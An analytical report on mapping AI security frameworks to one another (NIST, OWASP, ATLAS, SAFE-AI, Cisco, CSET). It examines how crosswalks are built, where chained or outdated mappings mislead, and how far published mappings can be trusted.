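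Five researchers read all three documents line by line between May 2023 and May 2024. They looked for security concerns, defined as "any recommendation or policy that, if implemented as written, could compromise security measures". They rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4. Four industry experts then checked some of the concerns, mainly the most serious ones, and a concern needed the support of three experts to be kept. The researchers' agreement was high, at 0.88 for the NIST document on a scale where 1 is perfect.

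The audit found 136 concerns, 78 of them in the NIST document, and used them to calculate four measures. The table adds the counts of serious concerns from the audit's detailed sections and the percentages calculated from those counts.

| | NIST Playbook | UK toolkit | EU checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns | 78 | 30 | 28 |
| Concerns rated high or extremely high | 49 | 19 | 17 |
| Share implied by these counts | 62.8% | 63.3% | 60.7% |
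| Published compliance-security gap | 69.23% | 80.00% | 75.00% |
| Risk severity index | 10.54 | 10.10 | 9.21 |
| Average root cause score | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Attack vector index | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

The 69.23% figure is the compliance-security gap, which is the number of high-risk concerns divided by the number of all concerns. It therefore measures the share of the problems the researchers found that they judged to be serious. It can't measure the share of AI risks the framework leaves unaddressed, because that would require checking the framework against an independent list of risks.

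The formula can also give a document a worse score after it improves. If NIST corrected ten minor faults and left every serious one in place, the gap would grow from 49 out of 78 (63%) to 49 out of 68 (72%).

The audit's figures are also inconsistent. The published counts give 62.8% for NIST, and the discussion section has a third figure, 56.41%. With 78 concerns, the three percentages correspond to 54, 49 and 44 serious ones. The published figures for the other two documents don't match their counts either, and one table swaps the totals for the NIST and EU documents. Based on the counts in the detailed sections, the three documents' shares of serious concerns are within three percentage points of one another, so there is little support for ranking the UK toolkit as the worst.

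The other measures have problems too:

- The risk severity index appears to be the average of probability multiplied by severity, which has a maximum of 20. This is a reasonable summary of the researchers' opinions, but the three documents differ by only 1.33 points.
- The root cause score is the share of the total risk that comes from one kind of cause, such as vague wording. The shares for a document must add up to 1, so their average depends only on the number of causes. The NIST and UK documents have four causes each, which gives 0.25, and the EU checklist has three, which gives 0.33. The average says nothing about security.
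- The attack vector index multiplies each cause's share of the concerns by its root cause score and adds the results. Simply squaring the shares of the concerns and adding them reproduces all three published values. The index therefore measures how concentrated the concerns are. The EU checklist scores highest because 19 of its 28 concerns have the same cause, and this doesn't make it more open to attack.

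The discussion section also reports a root cause score of 8.50 for the EU checklist, which is impossible for a share of a total.

The incidents that illustrate the concerns are also poor evidence against the NIST framework. They include a data breach at the insurer Anthem in 2015 and a leak at the internet company Cloudflare in 2017, but the framework dates from 2023, so neither company could have been following it.

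The concerns in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* may still be valid. The paper points out that the NIST Playbook refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them and recommends "regular tracking" without saying how often, so two companies could follow the same sentence and do very different things. The paper also acknowledges that it judges the three documents as security guidance, which isn't their main purpose. An organization that uses the Playbook to plan its security could look for such phrases and write down its own limits and dates.

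## How is a crosswalk built, and what does a mapping claim?

Anyone who works with two of these documents has to translate between them. A crosswalk saves other people from repeating that work, but each row is still somebody's judgment about how two passages relate. Many crosswalks give only a pair of codes, so a reader can't tell whether the two passages mean the same thing, overlap slightly or depend on each other.

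NIST has published a method for recording more than that. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) wrote *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* for cybersecurity and privacy documents, not for AI, but they expect the method to work for any type of information.

### From a question to a finished table

Suppose a bank's testers record their results under NIST's 2025 attack classes, but the board wants them under the headings of OWASP's 2026 list for language models. Someone at the bank starts making a crosswalk.

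The first step is to write down what the crosswalk is for. Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording who will use it, why they need it, what kinds of element it connects, which direction it runs in and how complete it will be. The testers start with a NIST class and need the OWASP heading it belongs under. An auditor would need a different crosswalk between the same two documents, because they would start with an OWASP heading and ask which NIST classes the bank must test before that heading is complete.

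Next, the bank should name both editions in the crosswalk itself, because the publishers revise both documents.

The choice of elements determines how much work the mapping takes. NIST's 2025 index has 23 different identifiers and OWASP's list has ten entries, so the bank has 230 pairs to consider. A crosswalk from OWASP's list to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalog of controls, could be far larger. The catalog has 20 families of controls, and about 1,000 or more items in all according to cybersader's *Framework standards & tools*, a reference page from a small open-source project. The ten OWASP entries would make 200 pairs with the families but roughly 10,000 with the items. Mapping to families is quicker but much less informative, because a single family includes controls as different as spam filtering and error handling. Scarfone and colleagues leave the choice to the mapper, but warn that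 mapping at the lowest level may take too long and give more detail than anyone wants.

The bank's staff then compare the definitions in each pair and record the type of relation, along with the reason for it so that someone else can check the judgment. NIST's instructions for submitting crosswalks to it are unclear about whether a reason is required. *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Barrett, Keller and colleagues, 2024) lists the reason as required in a table for one style of mapping, but describes it as optional in the text.

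Scarfone and colleagues advise mappers to leave out weak and indirect relations, because a crosswalk full of them would be of little use. The advice is sensible, but it makes gaps hard to interpret. If a pair is missing from the bank's crosswalk, the staff may have found no relation, found a weak one and left it out, or never compared the two items.

The method calls for mapping a representative sample first and showing it to other experts, so that they can catch the mapper's bias before it affects all 230 judgments. Reading the pairs in the opposite direction also sometimes reveals relations that the mapper missed. If the comparison exposes duplicated or unclear wording in a source document, the mapper should tell the document's publisher.

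After that, the bank can publish the crosswalk, and someone has to keep it up to date.

### NIST's reference program

NIST keeps a public catalog of crosswalks through its National Online Informative References (OLIR) program. Each one compares a NIST publication, the "focal document", with a "reference document", which may come from NIST or anyone else. The overview *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Keller, Quinn and colleagues, 2024) explains how to use the catalog.

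The submitter of a crosswalk signs an agreement, fills in NIST's template and posts the result on a public website. NIST screens it and then opens a 30-day public review. The submitter then has another 30 days to deal with comments. The submitter must give the version and date of the reference document.

The screening doesn't mean that NIST agrees with the mappings. Keller and colleagues call a crosswalk "unilateral" if a third party made it and NIST doesn't own the reference document. NIST has not validated the judgments in a unilateral crosswalk. A crosswalk between OWASP's list and SP 800-53 would be unilateral even if OWASP wrote it. In a "bilateral" crosswalk, NIST owns both documents and has either made the mappings or checked and agreed to them. If the catalog has several crosswalks for the same two documents, Keller and colleagues generally favor those that are bilateral, those made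 by the reference document's owner, and those that state a type of relation.

The submitter must also state whether the crosswalk is comprehensive. The template has a row for every element of the NIST document, so blank rows show what the other document lacks, but it doesn't have a row for every element of the other document. If an AI attack has no counterpart in the NIST document, the submitter must answer "No" for the whole crosswalk, and a reader has to search the list of attacks to find which one is missing.

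### Plain, structural and supportive mappings

A plain mapping records only that two elements are related. NIST uses the term "concept crosswalk" only for a table of plain mappings, although most people call any table of mappings a "crosswalk".

In a typical example, Maloyan's PhD thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (October 2026) matches prompt injection to three example controls from SP 800-53, including SI-10 and AC-6. SI-10 covers checking inputs, which might stop an attack, while AC-6 covers least privilege, which limits the damage once an attack has succeeded. The table doesn't show this difference. A reader can conclude from a plain mapping only that the other element is probably worth reading.

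A structural mapping copies the hierarchy within a document, such as the link between an ATLAS technique and its sub-techniques. It requires no judgment from the mapper, but it doesn't show whether the narrower element is necessary for the broader one. In 2024, NIST's program accepted every mapping style except structural.

A supportive mapping shows how one element helps to achieve another. The mapper can add one of three properties to the relation "supports". Checking training data against published hashes, the digital fingerprints that reveal tampering, illustrates all three:

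- "Example of": checking the hashes is one way to detect tampered training data, but a developer could use another.
- "Integral to": calculating the hash of a downloaded file is a necessary part of checking it.
- "Precedes": the dataset's curator must publish the hashes before anyone can check against them, but publishing them isn't part of the check.

None of these means that the first element is enough to achieve the second. Scarfone and colleagues define "supports" as helping to achieve something "in whole or in part", possibly together with other elements. A supplier that reads "supports" as "satisfies" therefore claims too much. Only "identical", for elements with the same wording, and "equivalent", for elements with the same meaning, come close to justifying "satisfies".

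The supportive style also has a type for contradictions, called "contrary". One guide might call for keeping chatbot logs for a year, while another calls for deleting them after 30 days. A company that has to follow both needs to know about this conflict more than it needs to know where the guides agree.

### Set-theory mappings

The set-theory style treats each element as a set of contents and compares the sets. It is the most useful style for comparing two taxonomies because it shows which element is broader. The table shows what a company can conclude if it has fully dealt with one of two elements, A and B.

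| A's relation to B | Meaning | A company that has dealt with A | A company that has dealt with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | A and B have the same content | has also dealt with B | has also dealt with A |
| Subset of | B contains all of A and more | has dealt with part of B | has also dealt with A |
| Superset of | A contains all of B and more | has also dealt with B | has dealt with part of A |
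| Intersects with | A and B share some content, and each has more | has dealt with an unknown part of B | has dealt with an unknown part of A |
| Not related to | A and B share nothing | knows nothing new about B | knows nothing new about A |

The mapper must also state whether the comparison is based on wording alone (syntactic), meaning (semantic), or the results of carrying out the two instructions (functional). For example, limiting how many queries a customer can make and charging heavily for extra queries are different measures, but they are functionally similar because both discourage people from copying a model.

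The relationship between two statements can depend on whether a mapping compares their wording (syntactic grounds) or their meaning (semantic grounds). NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and Privacy Framework each contain a sentence about managing identities and credentials. The sentences are almost identical, but one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals", and the last few words are in a different order. They intersect on syntactic grounds, but are equal on semantic grounds if "users" and "individuals" refer to the same people.

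NIST's advice on choosing between these answers is inconsistent. Barrett and colleagues tell mappers to use the strictest grounds that apply, and syntactic grounds are the strictest. They also tell mappers to seek the highest score for the relation's strength, which favors "equal". NIST recorded this pair as equal on semantic grounds, which is reasonable, but a general rule to seek high scores could encourage mappers to overstate similarities.

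In AI security too, entries with similar names can differ in scope. OWASP's 2025 entry for prompt injection includes jailbreaking, while ATLAS has a separate technique for jailbreaking. On semantic grounds, OWASP's entry is therefore broader than ATLAS's prompt injection technique, although someone who compared only the names would call them equal.

Many AI security crosswalks match attacks to controls, and none of NIST's styles fits this well. A control isn't a subset of an attack, and "supports" means helping to achieve something, whereas a control is meant to stop the attack. Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method, which can't map the components of a technology to threats and countermeasures. They allow custom styles but ask mappers to talk to NIST first. A simpler solution is to rewrite the attack as a goal, such as "prevent prompt injection", and record that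 the control supports it.

### Why overlap isn't coverage

Suppose three documents cover six numbered attacks between them:

- A covers {1, 2, 3}.
- B covers {3, 4, 5}.
- C covers {5, 6}.

A and B both cover attack 3, so a mapper can correctly record that they intersect. But an organization that has followed B has dealt with only one of the three attacks in A. If its compliance software counts any overlap as coverage, it will show A as fully covered.

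This error doesn't average out over a longer list. If a list has ten entries with three attacks each, and an organization's controls handle one attack in every entry, the software will report all ten entries as covered, even though the controls handle only 10 of the 30 attacks. Even that count gives every attack equal weight, though attacks are rarely equally important.

Coverage also depends on direction. B covers half of the attacks in C, but C covers only a third of those in B.

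NIST's optional strength score, from 0 to 10, doesn't solve the problem. Barrett and colleagues suggest 1 to 3 for elements that are much more different than similar, which would suit A and B. But if one document covers two attacks and another covers the same two plus 18 more, the pair would also get a low score, even though anyone who follows the longer document has dealt with everything in the shorter one. A mapper could avoid this by recording what share of each document the other covers or, better still, by listing the attacks that only one of them covers.

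### When mappings can be chained

A and B share attack 3, and B and C share attack 5, but A and C have no attack in common. If a company used B to count its work on A toward C, it would get credit for C even though that work addresses none of C's attacks.

Similarly, chaining two of Kiribuchi and colleagues' matches would map one of EchoLeak's ATLAS codes to the wrong NIST class.

Chaining works for subsets. If one element falls entirely within a second, and the second within a third, then the first falls within the third. For example, every clean-label backdoor is backdoor poisoning, and OWASP's entry for data and model poisoning includes backdoor poisoning, so a tester can report a clean-label backdoor under that entry.

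The same reasoning gives a rule for other combinations:

| A's relation to B | B's relation to C | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Any | A has the same relation to C as B does |
| Subset | Subset | A is a subset of C |
| Superset | Superset | A is a superset of C |
| Superset | Subset | They share at least everything in B |
| Superset | Intersects | They share something |
| Intersects | Subset | They share something |
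| Subset | Not related | They share nothing |
| Subset | Superset or intersects | Nothing |
| Intersects | Superset or intersects | Nothing |

A subset mapping combined with a superset mapping is easy to misinterpret. NIST classifies both membership inference and model extraction as privacy attacks, but a defense against one won't necessarily help against the other.

These rules also require both mappings to use the same edition of B and to be based on compatible grounds. For example, if A matches B only in its results, and B matches C in meaning, A and C may still differ in meaning.

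### The arithmetic of a hub

People chain mappings despite these problems because it saves a great deal of work. Comparing every pair among *n* documents directly takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 crosswalks, or 325 for 26 documents. If mappers choose one of the 26 as a hub document and match each of the others to it, they need only 25.

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) connects 51 risks from four OWASP lists to 25 other frameworks, so the four lists together act roughly as a hub.

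A hub also reduces maintenance. Suppose each of the 26 documents has one new edition a year, and each new edition requires checking every crosswalk that uses the document. Direct crosswalks between every pair of documents would require 26 × 25 = 650 checks a year. With a hub there would be 50, of which 25 come from the hub's own new edition. The hub should therefore be a document that changes slowly.

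This saving leaves 300 of the 325 possible pairs without a direct comparison, because they don't include the hub. Readers can compare those pairs only by chaining mappings through the hub, with the losses that involves.

NIST's catalog has a tool that finds connections between reference documents through a shared focal document. In one example, Keller and colleagues start with a requirement from SP 800-171, which covers sensitive government information held by contractors. That requirement maps to a control in SP 800-53, which maps to four items in the Cybersecurity Framework. An analyst can begin with those four items instead of searching the whole framework.

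Keller and colleagues present these results as leads rather than findings. They call the connected elements "potentially related" and the connections non-authoritative. They warn that even when the relation between two elements is "equal", implementing one doesn't imply compliance with the other. Every focal document is a NIST publication, so the catalog could connect ATLAS to an OWASP list only through a NIST document.

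Chaining through a hub with broad entries links many controls that are barely related. If 12 controls in one framework and 15 in another all map to OWASP's entry for prompt injection, chaining produces 12 × 15 = 180 pairs of supposedly related controls. One pair might match staff training with a limit on an agent's permissions, which have little in common except that both may help against prompt injection.

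A hub can also hide real matches. ISO/IEC 27090 and the OWASP AI Exchange both cover output injection, but NIST's 2025 index has no entry of that name. Someone who used the index as a hub might miss the match between the other two documents.

### How new editions break old mappings

A mapping can be correct when made and become false later without anyone changing it. This can happen with OWASP's list for language models because its codes follow the ranking, so a code can refer to a different risk when the ranking changes. The table takes the 2023 names from Maloyan, the 2025 names from HackerOne's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025* and the 2026 order from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

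| Code | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM02 | Insecure output handling | Sensitive information disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure |
| LLM06 | Sensitive information disclosure | Excessive agency | Unbounded consumption |
| LLM07 | Insecure plugin design | System prompt leakage | Misinformation |
| LLM08 | Excessive agency | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Hidden context exposure |

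Only LLM01, prompt injection, has kept both its code and its name in all three editions. Eight of the ten codes changed meaning between the 2025 and 2026 editions.

Using the wrong edition can lead a company to the wrong controls. Maloyan matches insecure output handling to two example controls in SP 800-53, SI-10 and SI-11, and sensitive information disclosure to four different ones, PT-2, PT-3, AC-3 and SC-8. If someone copied the first match into a spreadsheet as "LLM02: SI-10, SI-11" without a year, a reader with the current list would take LLM02 to mean sensitive information disclosure. They would apply the controls for insecure output handling to that problem and might think the work was finished.

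Maloyan's thesis maps to the 2023 OWASP list, which is two editions behind the current one. The table names the edition, so its mappings aren't false. Elsewhere the thesis uses codes such as LLM07 and LLM08 without a year, although it usually also gives the name or subject of the risk. The old list's gaps are a bigger problem. The thesis relates attacks on agents to the 2023 entries for excessive agency and insecure plugins, although OWASP now has a separate list for agents.

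A version number or exact publication date is a safer way to identify an edition than the year, which can be confusing. HackerOne labels the list before the 2025 edition "2024", while Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI* dates version 1.0 to August 2023.

An entry's code and name can stay the same while its definition changes. OWASP broadened several entries in 2026, so a mapping correctly recorded as "equal" in 2025 might now be "superset of". A search for changed codes would miss this, so finding it requires reading the new definition.

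NIST's program partly addresses this problem. Barrett and colleagues require a crosswalk's name to identify both documents, and their examples include the editions, as in "CSF-v1.1-to-Privacy-Framework-v1.0 (1.0.0)". The number in parentheses is the crosswalk's own version. Its first digit changes when users may have to revise work based on the previous version, its second when the submitter only adds relations, and its third when the submitter corrects spelling or style. But a crosswalk can stay at version 1.0.0 for years while new editions of both source documents are published.

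Submitters agree to maintain their crosswalks, but they can leave the program with ten business days' notice. NIST reviews the catalog periodically. According to cybersader's *OLIR*, the program does not automatically flag a crosswalk as out of date when one of its documents changes. ATLAS now has monthly releases, so a periodic review could easily come several editions late.

### What machine-readable formats can fix

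Two formats are common in this work. The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is NIST's format for information about controls, and it can use the set-theory relations. Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX) is a format for sharing information about threats and incidents. OWASP's *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, which used both formats in an earlier release, offers an OSCAL export for compliance software and a STIX export of 50 AI incidents for security monitoring software.

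Such formats save people from copying tables by hand, which is slow and introduces errors. Software can check that every required field has a value, find every mapping that uses a particular control, and list the differences between two releases of a crosswalk. If the data includes the edition of each source document, it can also warn users when a newer edition exists.

But a valid file can still contain a wrong mapping. If someone wrongly records two elements as equal, every program that imports the file will repeat the mistake. Software can apply the chaining rules only if the mappings include relation types, so converting a crosswalk without them to OSCAL doesn't make it any safer to chain. Scarfone and colleagues note that software can convert most set-theory relations into supportive ones, but not "intersects with", because that relation doesn't show what kind of overlap exists, so a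 person has to look at the pair again.

Structured data doesn't prevent confusion over editions either. In the earlier release, the language model list is labeled as the 2025 edition, but the sample code looks up an entry as "LLM01", without the year. If the maintainers moved the data to the 2026 list and kept the same codes, a program that looked up "LLM06" would get unbounded consumption instead of excessive agency, probably without an error. Using OWASP's dated codes, such as "LLM06:2025", would prevent this.

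The maintainers also wrote software that checks OWASP's repositories, framework websites and other sources every week and opens a task when it finds something new. This provides the warning that cybersader criticizes NIST's program for lacking. Someone still has to read the new text and decide whether each affected mapping is still correct.

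## Which crosswalks exist, and how far can they be trusted?

OWASP, MITRE and NIST publish reusable crosswalks. Cisco and a research center at Georgetown University have combined existing documents into new frameworks. These organizations state which elements belong together but offer little evidence that another expert would agree or that the listed controls work.

### OWASP's crosswalk

OWASP's GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk of September 1, 2026 is the broadest of these products. It matches 51 risks from four OWASP lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS, the EU's AI Act, and documents from NIST and ISO. OWASP suggests using it to find controls for a risk, look for gaps in coverage, and turn OWASP's advice into a compliance program.

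Emmanuel Guilherme Junior, who leads OWASP's work on data security for generative AI, created the crosswalk and leads the project. An earlier release, 2.0.0, had 41 risks: 10 from the language model list, 10 from the agent list and 21 from the data list. If those three lists kept their length, the fourth list must have 10 entries.

Release 2.0.0 has 67 files, each mapping one list to one framework. OWASP offers them free as readable text and as structured data. Its description of the release gives three different counts of frameworks, 17, 20 and 23. The counts of 20 and 23 are compatible because the larger one includes three extra files on subjects such as software weaknesses and test cases. The 17 is probably left over from an older release.

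The September release came four weeks after OWASP reordered its language model list, so users should check which edition the crosswalk's codes follow.

The project's software checks the files for missing sections, broken links and wrong counts, but it can't check whether a control addresses a risk. A web app lets users tick the frameworks they have implemented and gives them a coverage score, which OWASP labels "tool-validated" if the user has evidence for at least 20 of the 41 entries. The accepted evidence includes results from attack-testing tools and compliance reports, and the crosswalk's own software generates compliance reports from the mappings. Unless OWASP excludes those reports, a mapping could count as evidence for itself.

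### Goal hijacking in three frameworks

The first entry on OWASP's agent list is goal hijacking (ASI01), in which an attacker gets an agent to pursue a goal other than the one its user set. OWASP's description of release 2.0.0 names a specific provision for some of the frameworks it maps to the agent list. The table shows how well three of these provisions fit goal hijacking.

| Framework | Provision OWASP highlights | Subject of the provision | Does the mapping hold? |
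|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Article 14, for every agent risk | Human oversight of high-risk systems | Partly |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A.5.2, for every agent risk | Assessing an AI system's impact | Weakly |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | GOVERN 1.7, for policy on agents' autonomy | Taking AI systems out of service safely | Not as stated |

Article 14 is a reasonable match, because a person who reviews an agent's actions may stop an action that an attacker has hijacked. But the article covers only systems that the law classifies as high-risk, so a company with an ordinary scheduling agent could wrongly conclude from the mapping that it has a legal duty.

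An impact assessment can show a company how much damage a hijacked agent could do, but it can help prevent that damage only if the company acts on it, for example by narrowing the agent's permissions.

GOVERN 1.7 is the weakest match because it covers shutting down AI systems, while the policy mapped to it covers what agents may do without approval. GOVERN 3.2, on roles and responsibilities for human oversight, would fit better.

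OWASP highlights Article 14 and A.5.2 for all ten agent risks, so those references don't help a company decide what to do about goal hijacking in particular.

OWASP also publishes a separate two-way crosswalk between its agent list and AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. The large crosswalk covers the same documents, so comparing the two crosswalks row by row would be an easy test of whether OWASP's contributors agree with one another.

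### SAFE-AI and the federal control catalog

As of April 2025, NIST had not revised its general catalog of controls, SP 800-53, for AI, so MITRE staff looked for the existing controls that matter most when a system includes AI. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) identifies 100 of them and connects them to threats based on ATLAS.

They divide a system into four elements: its environment (such as networks and storage), its software platform, the AI model and the data. For each threat, a table describes the concern in a few sentences and lists controls for each element. It also names a related ATLAS technique and describes the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the organization applies the controls. Assessors also get interview questions for each control.

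The residual risk column is the most useful part, and few other crosswalks have anything like it. For denial of service, Kressel and colleagues say that control SC-5 reduces the risk but leaves some extra cost or loss of quality. For several threats, they warn that access controls don't stop insiders, who already have access.

The rows are uneven, however. The row on stealing or exposing a model lists 15 controls, while the row on model poisoning lists only SR-3, which concerns supply chain processes. The text beside SR-3 recommends restricting access to models, testing continually and recording normal performance for comparison. A team that copied only the control codes into its compliance software would lose that advice.

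Some of the ATLAS references are also imprecise. The row on "insecure deserialization" describes prompt attacks on language models as the most prominent recent example, but it cites AML.T0050, ATLAS's technique for command interpreters. An analyst who searched for prompt injection, AML.T0051, would miss this row.

Maloyan's thesis maps threats to example controls from the same catalog, and five of those threats have a close counterpart in SAFE-AI, so readers can compare the two sets of judgments.

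| Threat | Maloyan's example controls | Those also in SAFE-AI's row | Controls in SAFE-AI's row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | SI-7, SR-3, SR-6 | None | 6 |
| Backdoors | SI-7, SR-4, SR-5 | SI-7, SR-5 | 17 |
| Denial of service | SC-5, CP-2 | SC-5 | 4 |
| Model theft | AC-3, AC-4, SC-28, IA-2 | AC-3, SC-28 | 15 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | PT-2, PT-3, AC-3, SC-8 | SC-8 | 15 |

Only six of Maloyan's 16 choices appear in SAFE-AI's rows, even though those rows are much longer. Some of the difference comes from how the two works define and divide the threats. That doesn't fully explain the difference on data poisoning, because Maloyan's three controls for it are missing from both SAFE-AI's row on that threat and its separate row on the training-data supply chain. One of the three, SI-7, covers integrity checks on software and information, such as the hash checks that NSA recommends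 against dataset poisoning. An agency that relied on those two rows would miss SI-7 unless it already knew to add it.

### Other mappings

NIST publishes crosswalks for its AI Risk Management Framework on its website. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) lists ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and the OECD's AI principles among the documents these crosswalks cover. The crosswalks are about governance, such as who is responsible for a system and how an organization documents its risks. A company can use them to apply its existing paperwork to a second framework, but not to find the ATLAS equivalent of a NIST attack class.

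The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has written its own catalog, the AI Controls Matrix, and supplies mappings from it to other standards. The mappings suit a cloud provider that wants to implement one catalog and answer questions from customers who use another.

RAND, a research organization, maps its recommended controls to several OWASP lists and explains in a sentence how each control helps. For example, it maps monitoring for unusual inputs and outputs to prompt injection and "LLM04: Model Denial of Service" because monitoring helps detect inputs designed to manipulate a model or slow it down. These explanations let readers judge each mapping and make it easier to notice outdated codes, such as LLM04, which now refers to supply chain risks.

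Paywalls cause a different kind of error. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a book on a coding agent, maps its controls to 17 frameworks. It took its ISO/IEC 27001 control numbers from summaries and warns that nobody has checked them against the standard, which costs money. Other crosswalks may have the same weakness without a warning.

Some publishers compare whole documents instead of their elements. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law separates operational frameworks, such as ISO/IEC 42001 and Singapore's AI Verify, from high-level ones, such as the Bletchley Declaration. The Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, has reviewed frameworks by the defender's role. These comparisons help people decide what to read, but they don't show which elements of one document correspond to those of another.

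### Cisco's integrated framework

Cisco, which sells networking and security products, wrote a taxonomy meant to cover the whole problem because it judged that each existing document covers only part of it. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) describes 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. A second part has 25 categories of harmful content. The taxonomy's structure resembles that of ATLAS, but it uses its own codes. For example, direct prompt injection is AITech-1.1, under objective OB-001 (goal hijacking).

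Cisco's taxonomy places each technique under one objective, although Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a technique often serves several. This avoids the repetition in NIST's index, where prompt injection appears under four goals. But someone who looks only under the data theft objective could miss an attack filed under goal hijacking.

The report also rates ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy, OWASP's lists, other industry guidelines and Cisco's own framework on seven points. Cisco's framework gets "Yes" on all seven. The other four together get three "Yes" ratings out of a possible 28.

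Cisco chose the seven points, and they closely follow its own design goals. One of them is "unified integration", which the other publishers weren't trying to provide. At least one rating also looks too harsh. The report gives ATLAS "No" for attacks on multiple agents and tools, when "Partial" would have been fairer. The ATLAS matrix that MITRE staff reproduced in SAFE-AI eight months earlier already had a technique for compromising a language model's plugins, and MITRE added techniques for attacking agents that autumn.

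The ratings don't show which elements correspond, so a company can't use them to convert its ATLAS reports into Cisco's codes.

### How CSET merged 52 documents

*Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most ambitious attempt to combine existing guidance. It merges the advice in 52 documents into one framework. The documents cover AI as well as ordinary cybersecurity, privacy and risk management, and their publishers include governments, standards bodies, companies and universities.

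The team extracted 7,741 recommendations from these documents. It used a mix of quantitative and qualitative methods to group them and distill them into 258 recommendations on 34 topics. On average, each final recommendation therefore stands for 30 original ones. CSET's *Key Takeaways from "Harmonizing AI Guidance"* arranges the topics in five categories:

| Category | Topics | Examples |
|---|---|---|
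| Governance | 8 | Risk management, supply chain, staff training |
| Safety | 10 | Testing, transparency, model safeguards |
| Security | 10 | Access control, vulnerabilities, network security |
| Privacy | 2 | Privacy program, handling personal information |
| Detection and response | 4 | Audit logging, incident response, recovery |

None of the framework's topics is named after an attack, so a company worried about evasion would have to look for relevant advice under headings such as testing and model safeguards. The framework is better suited to planning an organization's whole security program than to defending a particular model.

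According to CSET's executive summary, an organization would need more than 900 recommendations from at least seven other frameworks to cover roughly the same ground as the framework. This is good evidence that the framework is broad, but weaker evidence that little was lost in the merging, because replacing several precise instructions with one general instruction also shortens a list.

NSA's advice on training data shows how that could happen. It recommends that curators publish hashes, that developers check them, and that developers who have no trusted original compare captioned images across unrelated sites instead. An editor could merge these recommendations into "verify the integrity of training data", but readers would then have to work out again who should do what, and when.

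Merging can also hide how demanding a source is. For example, a merged recommendation only to restrict access to model weights is too little for a defense company, but if it also includes NSA's two-person rule for high-threat settings, a company with three employees can't follow it.

CSET suggests using the framework to find and prioritize the practices that stood out most across the source documents. Recurrence is a reasonable first clue, but publishers borrow heavily from one another, so a recommendation that appears in ten documents may reflect the judgment of only two or three groups of experts. Counting independent origins would be better than counting documents, though much harder.

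Each recommendation in the framework also has an "AI score", which shows how much of its content came from guidance written specifically for AI. An organization with an established security program could start with the high-scoring recommendations, since it probably follows many of the others already. A low score doesn't mean a recommendation is unimportant for AI, because the score only reflects where the advice came from. Ordinary access control, for example, would presumably score low even though it protects a model's weights from theft.

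Merged recommendations leave out much of the practical detail, partly because many of the original documents lacked it. In *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) tried to supply that detail. They collected more than 1,200 papers, reports and other resources and arranged the advice in 18 groups of actions, from self-assessment to improvement. For each step, they identify when it happens, which part of the system it concerns and which team is likely to carry it out, and they link the step to the 2025 framework.

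Crichton and colleagues acknowledge that this guide is still "one-size-fits-all" and plan to adapt it to particular uses later. It emphasizes generative AI, so the maker of a virus scanner would find less in it than the maker of a chatbot. They describe it as a snapshot and stopped collecting resources in late 2025, so it predates OWASP's 2026 list for language models and the published version of ISO/IEC 27090.

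The table compares the main products. NIST's governance crosswalks are separate tables and vary in size.

| Product | What it joins | Size | What an entry states | Format and upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP crosswalk | Four OWASP lists to 25 frameworks | 51 risks | Which controls address a risk | Files, software and a web app; weekly automated search for changes in release 2.0.0 |
| SAFE-AI | Threats based on ATLAS to SP 800-53 | 100 controls | Which controls matter for each part of a system, and what risk remains | Report of April 2025 |
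| NIST's governance crosswalks | AI Risk Management Framework to other governance documents | Varies | Which provisions correspond | Documents on NIST's website |
| Cisco framework | Attacks and harmful content, in a new taxonomy | 40 techniques, 112 subtechniques | Which objective a technique serves | Report of December 2025; Cisco promises updates |
| CSET framework | 52 guidance documents, merged | 258 recommendations | What an organization should do | Report of September 2025, with a follow-up in April 2026 |

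### Do different mappers agree?

The basic test of a crosswalk is to have two people make it independently and compare the results. The percentage of pairs they agree on can be misleadingly high, because most pairs of elements are unrelated and both people will leave them blank.

Suppose two bank employees each compare the 23 identifiers in NIST's index with OWASP's ten entries for language models. Each records 20 mappings among the 230 possible pairs, but only ten mappings appear on both lists. They agree on 210 pairs, or 91%, even though each list is missing half of the other's mappings.

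Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Two people who each marked 20 of the 230 pairs at random would agree on about 84% of all the pairs. The observed agreement is 0.913, so kappa is (0.913 − 0.841) / (1 − 0.841), or about 0.45.

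No one appears to have published a measurement of this kind for OWASP's crosswalk, SAFE-AI or NIST's governance crosswalks. The closest evidence comes from smaller projects, several of them outside AI security.

*UGAF-ITS* (2026), which joins three AI governance frameworks for transport systems, acknowledges that its research team did the mapping without measuring independent agreement. The team plans to have two practitioners classify 30 obligations separately, aiming for a kappa of at least 0.70. The paper says the crosswalk will need revision if the results are unstable. OWASP could run a similar test on its own crosswalk with two volunteers and a sample of rows.

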